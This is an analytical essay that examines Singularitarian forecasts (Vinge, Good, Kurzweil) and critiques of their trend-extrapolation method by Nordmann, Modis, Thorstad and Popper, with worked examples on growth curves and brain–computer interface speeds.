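# Does criticism of their method refute long-range forecasts of a technological singularity?

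## What do Singularitarian forecasts claim, and how are they made?

A technological singularity is a supposed point at which accelerating technology, usually through the creation of superhuman intelligence, breaks the continuity of human history. A Singularitarian forecast is a prediction that such a point will come. Most of these forecasts rest on a long-run trend, often in the price or speed of computers, and many include a date. The best-known date is 2045, which the American inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005) argued for in *The Singularity Is Near* and has stood by since.

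Critics have attacked such forecasts for decades, and much of their criticism concerns the method of using a curve on a chart to predict an event in a given year. Forecasters make different claims, so we need to know what they are before judging the criticism.

### Four versions of the idea

The word "singularity" first appears in this sense in Stanislaw Ulam's memoir of his friend, the mathematician John von Neumann. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation between them about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live. He wrote that both seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not continue in its familiar form. This single sentence gives no date or mechanism and does not mention thinking machines. Ulam does not make clear which of the two men put it that way. Later writers attribute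 the sentence to von Neumann, and Kurzweil reads into it the more specific claim that progress is exponential, which Ulam never makes.

The British statistician Irving John Good proposed a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though later writers usually date it to 1965). He opened the paper by declaring that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, which he defined as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The argument does not depend on a trend line, and it gives no date because it starts from a machine that somebody must first build.

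Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, combined Good's idea of an intelligence explosion with the trend in computer hardware. According to the political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, Vinge declared in 1983 that the singularity was inevitable, but held that nobody could yet predict the process that would bring it about and that the process was "not important". Ten years later, in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) specified four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that wake up together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. The first three depend largely on better hardware, which had improved steadily for decades. "Based largely on this trend", he expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years.

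Vinge forecast the creation of superhuman intelligence, with the end of "the human era" to follow shortly after. He wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence were created before 2005 or after 2030. He gave specific years to keep his date from sliding, because a fellow writer, Charles Platt, had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been promising as much for the previous thirty years. Vinge himself quotes Good's view that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not be built within the twentieth century.

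Kurzweil defines the Singularity as a period when technology changes so quickly and profoundly that it transforms human life irreversibly. He expects people to merge with machines rather than be replaced by them. He also thinks that people today can say meaningful things about life after the Singularity, whereas Vinge saw it as a point at which all existing models fail. *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) describes the event as merging with AI and so gaining millions of times the computing power that biology provides.

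Is there one idea under all this? The computer scientist Amnon Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, thinks so. He finds three elements in every careful account of a singularity due by the middle of this century:

- acceleration, meaning faster and faster growth in some quantity, such as computing power per dollar or economic output
- discontinuity, a turning point past which earlier experience is no guide
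- superintelligence, minds so far beyond ours that ordinary measures of intelligence lose their meaning

Vinge, Good and Kurzweil all fit this definition, with different emphases. Von Neumann's remark does not, because it leaves out superintelligence. Vinge noticed this and said that for him superhumanity was the essence of the singularity. Eden reports that the physicist Eric Chaisson accepts acceleration and superintelligence but sees no discontinuity, because on a cosmic scale the next step looks no more important than earlier ones. Evidence for one kind of singularity does not necessarily support another, since, as Eden warns, the word covers two very different scenarios, one in which machines overtake people and one in which people enhance themselves.

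### Kurzweil's law and his two dates

Kurzweil's forecasts, which have drawn most of the criticism, rest on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. The narrow form of the law concerns information technology. Kurzweil writes that computing gets exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. When one technology reaches its limits and levels off, another takes over, so overall growth stays exponential. Fisher and Severini quote his phrase for this pattern, "a cascade of S-curves". On this view, Moore's law, the observation that transistors keep shrinking and computers keep getting more powerful, is part of a longer trend that began before transistors and will continue after them.

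In the broad form, Kurzweil extends the law to evolution in general. He plots milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer on a single chart to show the gaps between them shrinking. He estimates that the rate of "paradigm shift", by which he means fundamental technical innovation, doubles every decade, and concludes that the twenty-first century will bring about twenty thousand years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. The broad form is much harder to measure than the narrow one because paradigm shifts, unlike the price of a calculation, have no unit.

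Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 is worded differently across sources, and the versions are not equivalent. His 2005 book claims that computers will pass the Turing test, in which a judge converses with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which, by the end of the 2020s. Futurism's *Ray Kurzweil's predictions* quotes a later interview in which he said that an AI will pass "a valid Turing test" in 2029 and so reach human levels of intelligence. PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045* reports that he gives the same year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across a wide range of mental work. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him as predicting an AI that can "do everything that any human being can do". A program might fool a judge in conversation but be unable to run a laboratory or repair a boiler.

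Kurzweil predicts that the Singularity will arrive in 2045. In an interview for WNYC Studios' *The Future Brain*, he said that the intelligence of the human and machine civilization will have multiplied a billionfold by then, a change he considers profound enough to deserve the name. His 2024 book puts the increase in the millions, apparently because it refers to what each person gains. Both figures measure computing power, which Kurzweil calls intelligence.

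### Which growth curves have a singularity?

Forecasters and critics both use "exponential" loosely, so formulas are useful here, where *x* is the quantity that grows and *t* is time.

| Growth | Formula | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | x = x₀ · e^(rt) | The doubling time is constant, at (ln 2)/r, and x is finite at every date. |
| Logistic | x = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m))) | Growth looks exponential at first, is fastest at date m, then levels off below the ceiling K. |
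| Hyperbolic | x = C / (T − t) | Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and x passes every bound as t approaches T. |

Only the hyperbolic curve has a mathematical singularity, at the date T. The curve arises when a quantity grows at a rate proportional to the square of its size, so that doubling the quantity makes it grow four times as fast.

Kurzweil models the growth of computing power in "The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited," an appendix to his 2005 book. He assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge of how to build computers, and that this knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power. Together, these assumptions give ordinary exponential growth. He then adds an exponentially growing research budget and gets a double exponential, in which the growth rate also grows. Assumptions of faster growth would produce a true singularity, with infinite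 knowledge at a finite date. He rejects them because infinite knowledge is hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy, and because a double exponential fits his data.

A double exponential curve is very steep but finite at every date, so the Singularity is not a feature of Kurzweil's curve. He acknowledges this, saying that the break exists from the standpoint of unenhanced humans, and in 2024 he called the word "singularity" a metaphor. The date 2045 therefore can't be derived from the curve without someone deciding how much growth is enough to count as the Singularity.

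### From a trend to a date

A typical Singularitarian forecast has four steps. The forecaster measures a trend, extrapolates it beyond the data, adds a linking premise (the claim that growth in the measured quantity will bring a particular capability), and predicts an event with a date. Such forecasts predate computers. Fisher and Severini describe how the historian Henry Adams, writing in the 1900s, took the doubling of coal extraction, turned it into a "Law of Acceleration", extended the law to human thought, and concluded that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The weak step in his forecast is clearly the linking premise, since coal extraction and human thought are different things.

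Kurzweil's trend is better chosen. He collected figures for calculating machines across the twentieth century and worked out how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy. In the appendix, he says this number doubled every three years early in the century, every two years in the middle, and every year by 2005. In his 2024 book, he adds that a dollar by then bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005, after inflation. That is a doubling about every sixteen months, somewhat slower than the yearly doubling he gave for 2005.

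To extrapolate, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* fits a double exponential to the twentieth-century data. The formula for the number of calculations per second per $1,000, written as a power of ten, is

exponent = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.

The formula gives 10^−5 calculations per second for 1900, or about one a day, and 10^9.4 per second for 2000, or a few billion. Extrapolated, it reaches 10^16 per second around 2023.

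The figure of 10¹⁶ calculations per second matters because of the linking premise. Kurzweil estimates that this would be enough to reproduce what all the regions of a human brain do, while a simulation that copied every neuron and connection in detail would need about 10¹⁹. By the same formula, $1,000 buys 10¹⁹ in about 2031, only eight years after it buys 10¹⁶. If the curve holds, even large mistakes about the brain delay the forecast only slightly. Vinge mentions a larger doubt, though. A minority of researchers suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believed. If they were right, the machines of 1992 could have been ten orders of magnitude short of a brain.

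Software is the more serious part of the link. Kurzweil accepts that a computer as fast as a brain is not necessarily as clever as one, and calls hardware "necessary but not sufficient". In 2005 he argued that scientists would get the software by reverse-engineering the brain. The resolution of brain scans was doubling every year, databases of results were doubling too, and working models followed soon after the data, so he concluded that effective software models of human intelligence should exist by the mid-2020s. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), a step-by-step reconstruction by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, found a gap in this argument. The argument suggests that the software will come quickly in some sense, but Kurzweil never measures that progress in years or compares it with the hardware curve, so it is unclear why the two should arrive together.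 In 2024 he credited AI's startling breakthroughs to new algorithms and very large data sets instead of reverse-engineering the brain, but he kept the same dates. Perhaps the dates don't depend on how the software is developed, or perhaps the software argument never had much influence on them.

With hardware in the early 2020s, software by the middle of the decade and a few years' margin, human-level machines by 2029 follow. The step to 2045 takes more arithmetic, which AI Impacts sets out:

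1. In the early 2030s $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second, and the world will spend about a trillion dollars a year on computing. New machines will then add at least 10²⁶ calculations per second every year.
2. All living human brains together perform about 10²⁶ (ten billion people at 10¹⁶ each). So each year's new machines will roughly equal the whole of humanity.
3. By the mid-2040s $1,000 alone will buy 10²⁶, and a year's production will be a billion times the capacity of all human brains.
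4. Kurzweil judges the change of the early 2030s too small to count as a singularity, and the change of the mid-2040s large enough.

One of AI Impacts' objections is that Kurzweil counts the machines produced each year when he ought to count all the machines in use, which probably makes little difference. Its objection to the last step of his argument is stronger. If adding a billion humanities' worth of computing every year will transform human life, it is unclear why adding one would not. A billion might serve as an upper bound, a level by which something disruptive must surely have happened, but it looks arbitrary as the point at which the event occurs. The curve also doesn't quite match the 2045 date, since the appendix puts 10²⁶ for $1,000 at about 2049, a few years later than the argument requires.

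### Three things a critic might mean

Objections to forecasts like this one tend to run together claims that need very different support.

A critic may say that the forecast is *false*, meaning that no singularity will come, or none by the stated date. The critic then needs an argument about the world. The philosopher John Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose both argued against the possibility of machine minds, and Vinge conceded that if either was right, we might never see a singularity. He also described what failure would look like, with hardware progress levelling off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the growing complexity of design. His concession qualifies Fisher and Severini's reading that he thought the Singularity inevitable. By 1993 he claimed that the Singularity will happen if it can.

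A critic may instead say that the forecast is *unsupported*, meaning that the reasons offered don't justify the confidence placed in it. AI Impacts' complaint about software is of this kind, as are the attacks on trend-reading by the philosopher Alfred Nordmann and by Theodore Modis, a physicist whose list of milestones Kurzweil had plotted. A flaw in the argument for 2045 shows that the argument fails, but the date could still turn out to be right.

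The most ambitious charge is that the forecast is *unsupportable*, because no evidence available today could justify any forecast of its kind. The philosopher Karl Popper's argument that nobody can predict the future growth of knowledge lends support to this charge. If the charge succeeds, every Singularitarian forecast is unsupported. But it would not show that any of them is false, and it seems to count equally against a confident prediction that no singularity will occur.

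The distinction matters because many people who expect AI to transform the world reject Kurzweil's argument for it. Fisher and Severini count the philosopher Nick Bostrom among them, listing him with the critics who accuse Kurzweil of leaving science for something closer to religion. They contrast Kurzweil's claim of inevitability with Bostrom's more modest position that a "posthuman" future is likely if current trends in technology continue and superintelligence proves technically feasible. Bostrom thinks both conditions are probable but not certain. Fisher and Severini doubt that he has fully shed the older way of thinking. The first condition is an extrapolation, and the second is part of what any linking premise has to assume, so a critic of Kurzweil's method can question Bostrom's position too.

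## How much can be read from a trend line?

In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), Nordmann objected to Singularitarian forecasts on three grounds. He doubted that technological progress has accelerated at all. He pointed out that Moore's law has limits, which the semiconductor industry has never denied. He also complained that forecasters apply a pattern from computer chips to fields where nobody has observed it.

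### Has progress accelerated?

Nordmann compared his own life with his grandmother's. He was born in 1956 and had seen the information age, the birth-control pill and a moon landing that led to little. She lived from the 1880s to the 1960s and saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and the computer. Child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80% in those years. He thinks people believe in acceleration because of a chart of productivity that is almost flat until about 1750 and then rises steeply. He attributes the rise to capitalism, with its new markets and finer division of labour, and refuses to equate it with technological progress.

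The comparison of two lifetimes is weak evidence because anyone can add to the list of changes in either one, and there is no unit for measuring how much changed. One reader replied under the article with dozens of things that had changed daily life since about 1957, including pocket calculators, satellite navigation and magnetic resonance imaging.

Some quantities do have a unit, and their long-run record supports acceleration. In Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, the computer scientist Ed Felten claimed that virtually nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially. The AI researcher Paul Christiano objected in the comments that population growth had risen from 0.001% a year to 0.01%, then 0.1% and 1%, and that almost every measure of human output shows the same pattern. But he added that economic output has grown at a roughly steady rate since 1950.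 Nordmann's case is therefore stronger for his own lifetime than for the whole historical record.

On Moore's law, he makes the useful point that it predicted so well partly because the industry adopted it as a road map and spent heavily to meet it. His charge that Singularitarians extend the law indefinitely doesn't quite fit Kurzweil, whose cascade of S-curves allows for chips to reach their limits. The charge that they export it to other fields is harder to answer. One of Nordmann's examples is the "lab on a chip", which takes more and more measurements from a drop of blood. Some people infer that doctors will soon be telling patients about diseases they cannot cure. But doctors already have more measurements than they can use, and diagnosis would have to wait for advances in pathology and physiology that no trend in chips can supply. (He also thinks such visions distract from present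 problems, which is a complaint about priorities.)

### From two bits a minute to speech

Nordmann's other example is the brain–computer interface, a device that turns recorded brain activity into commands or text. He writes that people could send a computer 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits, or five letters, a minute by 2006. He mocks the argument that if this rate of progress continues, such communication will be as fast as speech by 2020. He gives no source for the two figures and doesn't name anyone who made the argument.

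The speed rose from 2 to 40 bits in four years, so "this rate of progress" can mean either adding 9.5 bits every year, in a straight line, or multiplying the speed by 20 every four years, as a forecaster who believes in exponential growth will do. At eight bits to a letter, which is Nordmann's count, and five letters to a word, 40 bits make one word. *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*, a review of implanted devices, gives 160 words a minute for natural conversation.

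| | Bits per minute in 2020 | Words per minute in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 40 + 14 × 9.5 = 173 | about 4 |
| Constant ratio | 40 × 20^3.5 ≈ 1.4 million | about 36,000 |
| Needed to match speech | 6,400 | 160 |

Two data points allow forecasts that differ by a factor of more than 8,000, and neither forecast matches the speed of conversation in 2020. The straight line is still far below it, while the constant ratio would have passed it before 2013. To reach it in 2020, speeds had to double about every 23 months from 2006, but they had doubled about every 11 months between 2002 and 2006. Twenty-three months is within the range Nordmann quotes for Moore's law. Perhaps the forecaster took the pace from chips and ignored the interface's own record, which would be the habit Nordmann complains of.

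*Brain-to-Language Decoding* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) lists decoding speeds of 15.2 words a minute for 2021, 62 for 2023, 31.6 for 2024 and 56 for 2026. The record is 78, from a 2023 system limited to a vocabulary of 1,024 words. About a quarter of the words in its output were wrong, according to *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026).

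A chart of speed alone would show no progress after 2023, but accuracy improved a great deal. Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, followed a man whom amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) had left paralysed and barely able to speak. He used his implant at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years and averaged 56 words a minute. The system decoded 53% of his sentences perfectly at the first attempt. It got over 99% of the words right at about 31 words a minute when he read set sentences aloud as best he could, and 96.5% right at about 50 words a minute when he mouthed them silently. Yang and colleagues decline to pool results like these, because the tasks and conditions differ too much.

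*Inside the neural implant letting paralyzed patients type*, from The Brighter Side of News, offers a closer comparison with Nordmann's letters. It reports that a man with a spinal cord injury typed 110 characters a minute by attempting finger movements, 22 times the 2006 figure.

The forecast failed. A year after it was due, the speed that Yang and colleagues list was about a tenth of conversational speed, and in 2026 the home user reached about a third. Nordmann was right to doubt the date, but his ridicule looks less justified, because the cautious straight line would have given less than six words a minute for 2026, about a tenth of what the home user managed.

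He was also wrong about the main obstacle. He thought it was the concentration needed to send each bit, and that easing it would require far more knowledge of how particular thoughts correspond to processes in the brain. Card and colleagues did not need to know how the brain represents a thought. They placed electrodes in the part of the brain that controls the muscles of speech, recorded what happened when the man tried to talk, and converted the signals into speech sounds and then words. Effort still matters, though, since the man switched to silent mouthing because it tired him less, and fatigue affected the accuracy of his sentences.

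### Why early data cannot show a ceiling

Two points are very little evidence for a trend, but more points don't solve the problem if they all come from the early part of a curve. Suppose a quantity starts at 1. In one case it doubles every year without limit. In two others it follows a logistic curve, x = K / (1 + (K − 1) · 2^(−t)), with the ceiling K at 1,000 or 10,000.

| Years | No ceiling | Ceiling of 10,000 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
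|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 32 | 31 |
| 7 | 128 | 126 | 114 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 929 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 7,662 | 970 |

After five years, a measurement error of a few per cent is enough to hide the differences between the three worlds. After ten years the lowest ceiling is obvious, but the curve is already halfway to it. The other two worlds still differ by only a tenth at that point, but by a factor of four after fifteen years.

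In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) calculated how long an observer must wait to tell a logistic curve from an exponential. When a logistic curve has reached a fraction *p* of its ceiling, the exponential that matched it at the start is higher by a proportion *p*/(1 − *p*). Modis holds that nobody could confuse the two once this gap reaches 15%, which happens when *p* is 13% and the logistic curve still has about a sevenfold increase to come. Real data are noisy, so the observer may have to wait longer.

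An exponential that fits well today is therefore poor evidence that no ceiling is near, and equally poor evidence for any particular ceiling. Modis reports that ceilings estimated from the early part of an S-curve can be wrong by 75% in either direction, even at a confidence level of 90%. Judging by his own population figures, the error can be far larger. He got a ceiling of about 9 billion people from twentieth-century data, but 1.75 trillion by the year 2700 from data since the time of Christ. He concedes that a date like 2700 belongs in fiction. He also describes the second curve as 23% complete, which can't be right, since 6 billion people are about a third of one per cent of 1.75 trillion.

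### Modis against Kurzweil

Modis is both a critic of Kurzweil and a source of his data. In *The Singularity Myth*, a review of Kurzweil's 2005 book, Modis (2006) says that all the data for the first chapter's charts of ever more frequent milestones came from two of his own articles. Modis had collected fourteen lists of milestones, and he acknowledges their weaknesses. Only one, the astronomer Carl Sagan's "cosmic calendar", covered the whole period with dates. The Nobel laureate Paul Boyer sent a complete list without dates, so Modis added them. Another list consisted of Modis's own guesses, and one came from an assignment that a biology professor had posted for his class. Kurzweil added a fifteenth list, the average of thirteen of the others, and, according to Modis, presented all fifteen as independent sources.

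Better lists might not help, because people remember recent events more easily than distant ones. Modis suspects that this alone could produce the crowding on the chart. An acquaintance told him that he should have included Facebook, which she thought was as important as the internet. He wondered whether anyone would remember either in a thousand years. This possible bias is a serious objection to the broad form of Kurzweil's law, about evolution in general, but not to the narrow form, because the price of a calculation doesn't depend on what people remember.

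The forecast also depends heavily on which curve is fitted to the milestones. Modis grouped 302 of them into 28 clusters and found that an exponential and a logistic curve fitted almost equally well. The exponential curve put the next great milestone in 2009 and implied one every six days by 2022. The logistic curve put the next one in 2033 and the one after that in 2078. In 2012 Modis argued that the milestone due in 2009 had not appeared, but judging which recent events will prove momentous has the same weakness as the lists.

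Modis criticizes Kurzweil for printing a correlation coefficient, R², beside his fits as if it proved they were good. A steep line and an almost flat one correlate perfectly with each other, so a high R² does not show that a curve describes the data well. Modis prefers chi-square, which measures how far the data lie from the curve. For the output of the American economy, chi-square was 1,112 for a logistic curve and 3,250 for Kurzweil's exponential, so the logistic curve fit better.

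The other complaint concerns the "knee", the point where Kurzweil says the exponential turns explosive. An exponential has no such point, and the apparent knee moves if the vertical axis is stretched. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, a reply to a different critic, Kevin Kelly, Kurzweil accepts that an exponential looks the same everywhere. He maintains that growth is still explosive once it reaches "transformative levels", and cites the early internet, which grew from 10,000 to 20,000 nodes in a year. That is a fair reply, but someone still has to decide which level counts as transformative, just as someone had to choose the date 2045.

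Kurzweil and Modis disagree less on the main question than their tone suggests. Both think that every exponential eventually levels off. Kurzweil places the ceiling after the Singularity, too far away in his view to matter, and expects one S-curve to follow another until then. Modis replies that a succession of S-curves forms a larger S-curve, which also levels off. His examples are the discovery of the stable chemical elements, in four waves over three centuries, and the spread of Italian railways, in three waves.

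He derives a rule from this pattern. The small curves last longest near the middle of the large one, so if new products start to replace old ones three times as often as before, the underlying technology is about 87% exhausted. By the same rule, the accelerating "paradigm shifts" that Kurzweil celebrates would be a sign of exhaustion. But the rule assumes a large, symmetrical S-curve, and he and Kurzweil disagree about whether there is one.

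Modis also tried to estimate how much growth remains. In 2006 he judged from world population, American oil and Moore's law that a curve's "knee", where growth starts to look explosive, comes at between 3% and 28% of the ceiling. In 2012 he used the same three cases and got 7% to 13%, which leaves at most a fourteenfold increase after the knee. The range changed because he placed the knees by eye, although he had told Kurzweil that this cannot be done rigorously.

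Modis's forecasts have a mixed record. Using data up to 1988, he projected that AIDS would level off at 2.3% of American deaths, and later figures followed his curve closely until treatment brought deaths down. He did worse with transistors, predicting in 2012 that the number on a chip would grow less than eightfold before growth stopped. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2024) gives 3,500 transistors for the best circuits of 1972 and 114 billion for those of 2022, which is 25 doublings in 50 years. By Modis's account, the number doubled every two years until 2012, which accounts for 20 of them. That leaves about five doublings, or a 32-fold increase, for the decade in which he expected growth to slow.

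His internet forecast failed more plainly. He announced that the rush was over, that use in the United States had reached its ceiling at 72% of the population, and that use in the European Union would not rise much above 67%. By the early 2020s, about 90% of Americans were online. Modis had allowed for a new S-curve after a decade or so of slow growth, at least in countries that still lacked networks and schooling. Growth past a predicted ceiling can therefore be explained as a new curve rather than counted against his theory, and Kurzweil defends his exponentials in the same way.

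Kurzweil's own curve has also been wrong. His double exponential predicted about 10¹⁶ calculations per second for $1,000 in 2023. The Letters from Prometheus blog essay *Halfway to the Singularity* says his own data fell short of this by a factor of a hundred. A rough check gives a smaller gap. The formula yields about 5 × 10¹⁰ for 2005, and multiplying that by the 11,200-fold improvement he reported in 2024 gives about 5 × 10¹⁴, about twenty times too low. At the pace of those years, a twentyfold shortfall is a delay of about six years. Growth stayed exponential, but its rate did not rise as the formula predicted. Modis had warned about this in 2006. He said the double exponential appears only when Kurzweil divides chip performance by cost, and if both follow S-curves, the ratio need not keep accelerating.

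### Do good ideas get harder to find?

Even if computing keeps getting cheaper, a forecast of superhuman intelligence still needs a premise linking the two. A popular one is Good's intelligence explosion. Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that "general intelligence" is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. He disputes the next stage, in which self-improving machines grow more intelligent at an accelerating rate until they exceed people by orders of magnitude.

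Thorstad mainly argues that research has diminishing returns. He compares it to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. He also cites a study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues, which found that the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, even though Moore's law held. The industry kept up the pace by adding more people and money. This counts against Kurzweil's claim that each advance makes the next one easier.

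In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers had proposed the opposite, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If so, every generation of machines could improve on itself by at least as much as the last. His evidence was Alan Turing, whose capacity for design was only a little greater than an average person's, yet who helped to produce the computer. Thorstad answers that this is one observation from the very beginning of the field, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at design, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been cleverer than he was without being able to design a computer.

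A better reply accepts diminishing returns. Thorstad himself notes that Tom Davidson and David Roodman, who have modelled this kind of growth, build them into their equations. A simple model shows how growth could still accelerate. Let *A* be the level of the technology and *R* the research effort, and let

growth rate of A = c · R / A^β.

The exponent β measures how quickly further advances become harder to find as *A* rises. With human researchers, *R* depends on budgets, and growth slows unless budgets keep rising. If machines do the research, *R* may rise in proportion to *A*. The growth rate is then c · A^(1 − β), which increases over time as long as β is below 1.

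The semiconductor figures allow a rough estimate of β. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, a roughly three-million-fold increase, while the effort needed for each doubling rose eighteenfold. Since 18 is about 3,000,000^0.2, β is about 0.2. At that value, the effort needed for each doubling rises much too slowly to stop the feedback.

Thorstad answers that machines can't escape fishing-out, because it depends on which discoveries are left, not on who is looking for them. That is true, but it concerns what a fixed amount of research will yield, and the reply is about research effort that grows. His other arguments weaken the reply more, because they give reasons to doubt that effort would grow in step with the technology. One is about bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process can run faster and the remaining tenth cannot, the whole can become at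 most ten times faster, however many machines work on it. Chip factories, mines and power stations could each be the slow part.

The other argument is that additional computing power improves performance less and less. Thorstad cites Neil Thompson and colleagues, who surveyed chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration and found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains. If machine researchers improve that slowly, *R* rises with the logarithm of *A*, and the growth rate eventually falls even with a β of 0.2.

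How much this proves depends on the scale. Chess players measure strength by Elo rating, on which every 400 points multiply the expected odds of winning by ten. A linear gain in Elo is therefore an exponential gain in odds, and nobody has shown which of the two measures intelligence. Thorstad shows that the accelerating stage needs evidence that Chalmers did not supply. He neither shows nor claims that the stage is impossible, and his argument doesn't affect forecasts of human-level machines, such as Kurzweil's for 2029.

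### What a mechanism adds

Biostasis' *The singularity is not near* quotes a critic of Chalmers who says that extrapolation is a bad way to predict anything unless the forecaster understands the causes at work, and that nobody understands them in the case of intelligence. The general rule is too strong, since Moore's law served forecasters well for decades. But understanding the causes does give forecasters information that they can't get from a fitted curve.

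Forecasters can estimate where growth will stop if they have evidence for the ceiling that doesn't come from the curve. Modis explains logistic growth with rabbits in a fenced field, which multiply quickly at first and slow down as the space fills. Someone who measures the field and knows how much grass a rabbit eats can estimate the final number while the population is still doubling. Modis had no such independent evidence for the American internet. His 72% ceiling was a level at which growth seemed to have stopped, and he had no good reason why the remaining 28% should stay offline.

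Knowing the cause of a trend also helps a forecaster decide what to watch. Kurzweil's feedback between better computers and better design could produce a steady exponential, but so could an industry that spends more every year on an increasingly hard problem. The two look identical on a chart until budgets stop growing, when the second kind of growth slows down. A forecaster worried about such a slowdown could look at two things that don't appear on a chart of calculations per dollar: the price of a new chip factory, which Thorstad puts in the billions of dollars, and the size of transistors, which are only about ten atoms across.

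Forecasts based on causes can also be wrong. Nordmann had a good reason to expect brain–computer interfaces to stay slow, but it applied to only one way of using them, and engineers found another. The newer systems decode attempted speech, so they cannot produce words faster than the user tries to say them. Their speed should therefore level off at or below that of conversation, about 160 words a minute, however steeply earlier speeds rose.

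## Can future knowledge be predicted at all?

Nordmann underestimated brain–computer interfaces because engineers came up with an idea he had not foreseen. Karl Popper argued that such unforeseen ideas make it logically impossible to predict the course of history, however good the data. If he was right, Kurzweil could not fix his forecast with a better curve. Popper claimed less than the journalist Samuel Brittan, who said Popper's book "puts paid to all attempts at futurology", a verdict its publisher, Routledge, uses in advertising.

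### The argument in five steps

The argument appears in the preface that Popper (1957) wrote for *The Poverty of Historicism* (in Portuguese, *A Miséria do Historicismo*). By historicism he meant the belief that history follows laws or trends from which we can foretell its future course. Marxism was his main example. The preface has five steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
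2. No rational or scientific method can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theoretical history that does for societies what theoretical physics does for matter.
5. So historicists are attempting something impossible, and historicism collapses.

*Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* (McDonough, 2021) illustrates the first three steps with Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation because the population was growing and resources were finite. Malthus could not know what people would later learn about growing food, managing land and limiting births.

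Popper thought the second step was decisive and convincing in itself, since "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?* illustrates the point with the internet. If someone in 1957 had had a clear idea of how the internet would work, that idea would have been part of what was known in 1957.

Popper admitted that this remark is not a logical proof. He said he had constructed one elsewhere, and he eventually published it in *The Open Universe* (1982). The proof is meant to show that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. The predictor gets the answer only after the event, too late to count as a prediction. Popper extended the argument to a society of predictors who influence one another.

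A simple case shows why this is plausible. Someone multiplying two 50-digit numbers can't give the product before working it out. A quicker method would only produce the answer sooner.

Popper said that his argument refutes the prediction of history only to the extent that new knowledge may influence the outcome, a limit that Brittan's verdict leaves out. Economists can still predict that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. McDonough's example is a forecast that specified tax cuts will bring growth of 2–3% over the next twelve months, barring catastrophes. He thinks such forecasts may hold for a few years but not for ten, and certainly not for fifty. Some economists keep to a similar limit. Fisher and Severini report that Daron Acemoglu deliberately looked no more than ten years ahead when he estimated the economic effects of AI.

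### Laws, trends and prophecies

Popper accused historicists of confusing laws with trends. A law holds wherever its conditions are met, while a trend describes what has happened in a particular place and period, and lasts only as long as the circumstances that sustain it. A population that has grown for centuries can stop growing within a decade. Watching one process closely does not reveal a law either, just as someone who has seen only a single caterpillar will not expect it to become a butterfly.

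Popper did not object to extending a trend if the forecaster can state the conditions behind it and has reason to think they will last. He complained that historicists forget the conditions or cannot imagine them changing, which he called a poverty of imagination.

The narrow form of Kurzweil's law, about the price of computing, can survive this criticism if he states it conditionally: computing will keep getting cheaper as long as the industry keeps raising its research budgets and finds a successor to each exhausted technology. But the second condition requires inventions nobody has yet made, so Popper's doubt about predicting future knowledge still applies.

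The broad form of the forecast is harder to defend. Fisher and Severini quote Kurzweil calling the growth of order since the Big Bang "the ultimate story of our world" and the Singularity our "destiny". Popper described historicism as the view that the story of mankind has a plot, and Kurzweil's account is a clear modern example.

Popper also distinguished technological prediction from prophecy. A warning that a typhoon is coming is a prophecy in his sense, because nobody can prevent the typhoon. An engineer who says how to build a shelter that will withstand one makes a technological prediction, which tells people what will happen if they act in a certain way. Prophecies can be useful and scientific. Astronomers can predict eclipses far ahead because the solar system is isolated, stable and repetitive. Popper thought that modern society has none of these properties, and that scientists therefore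 cannot turn their conditional predictions about it into long-term prophecies.

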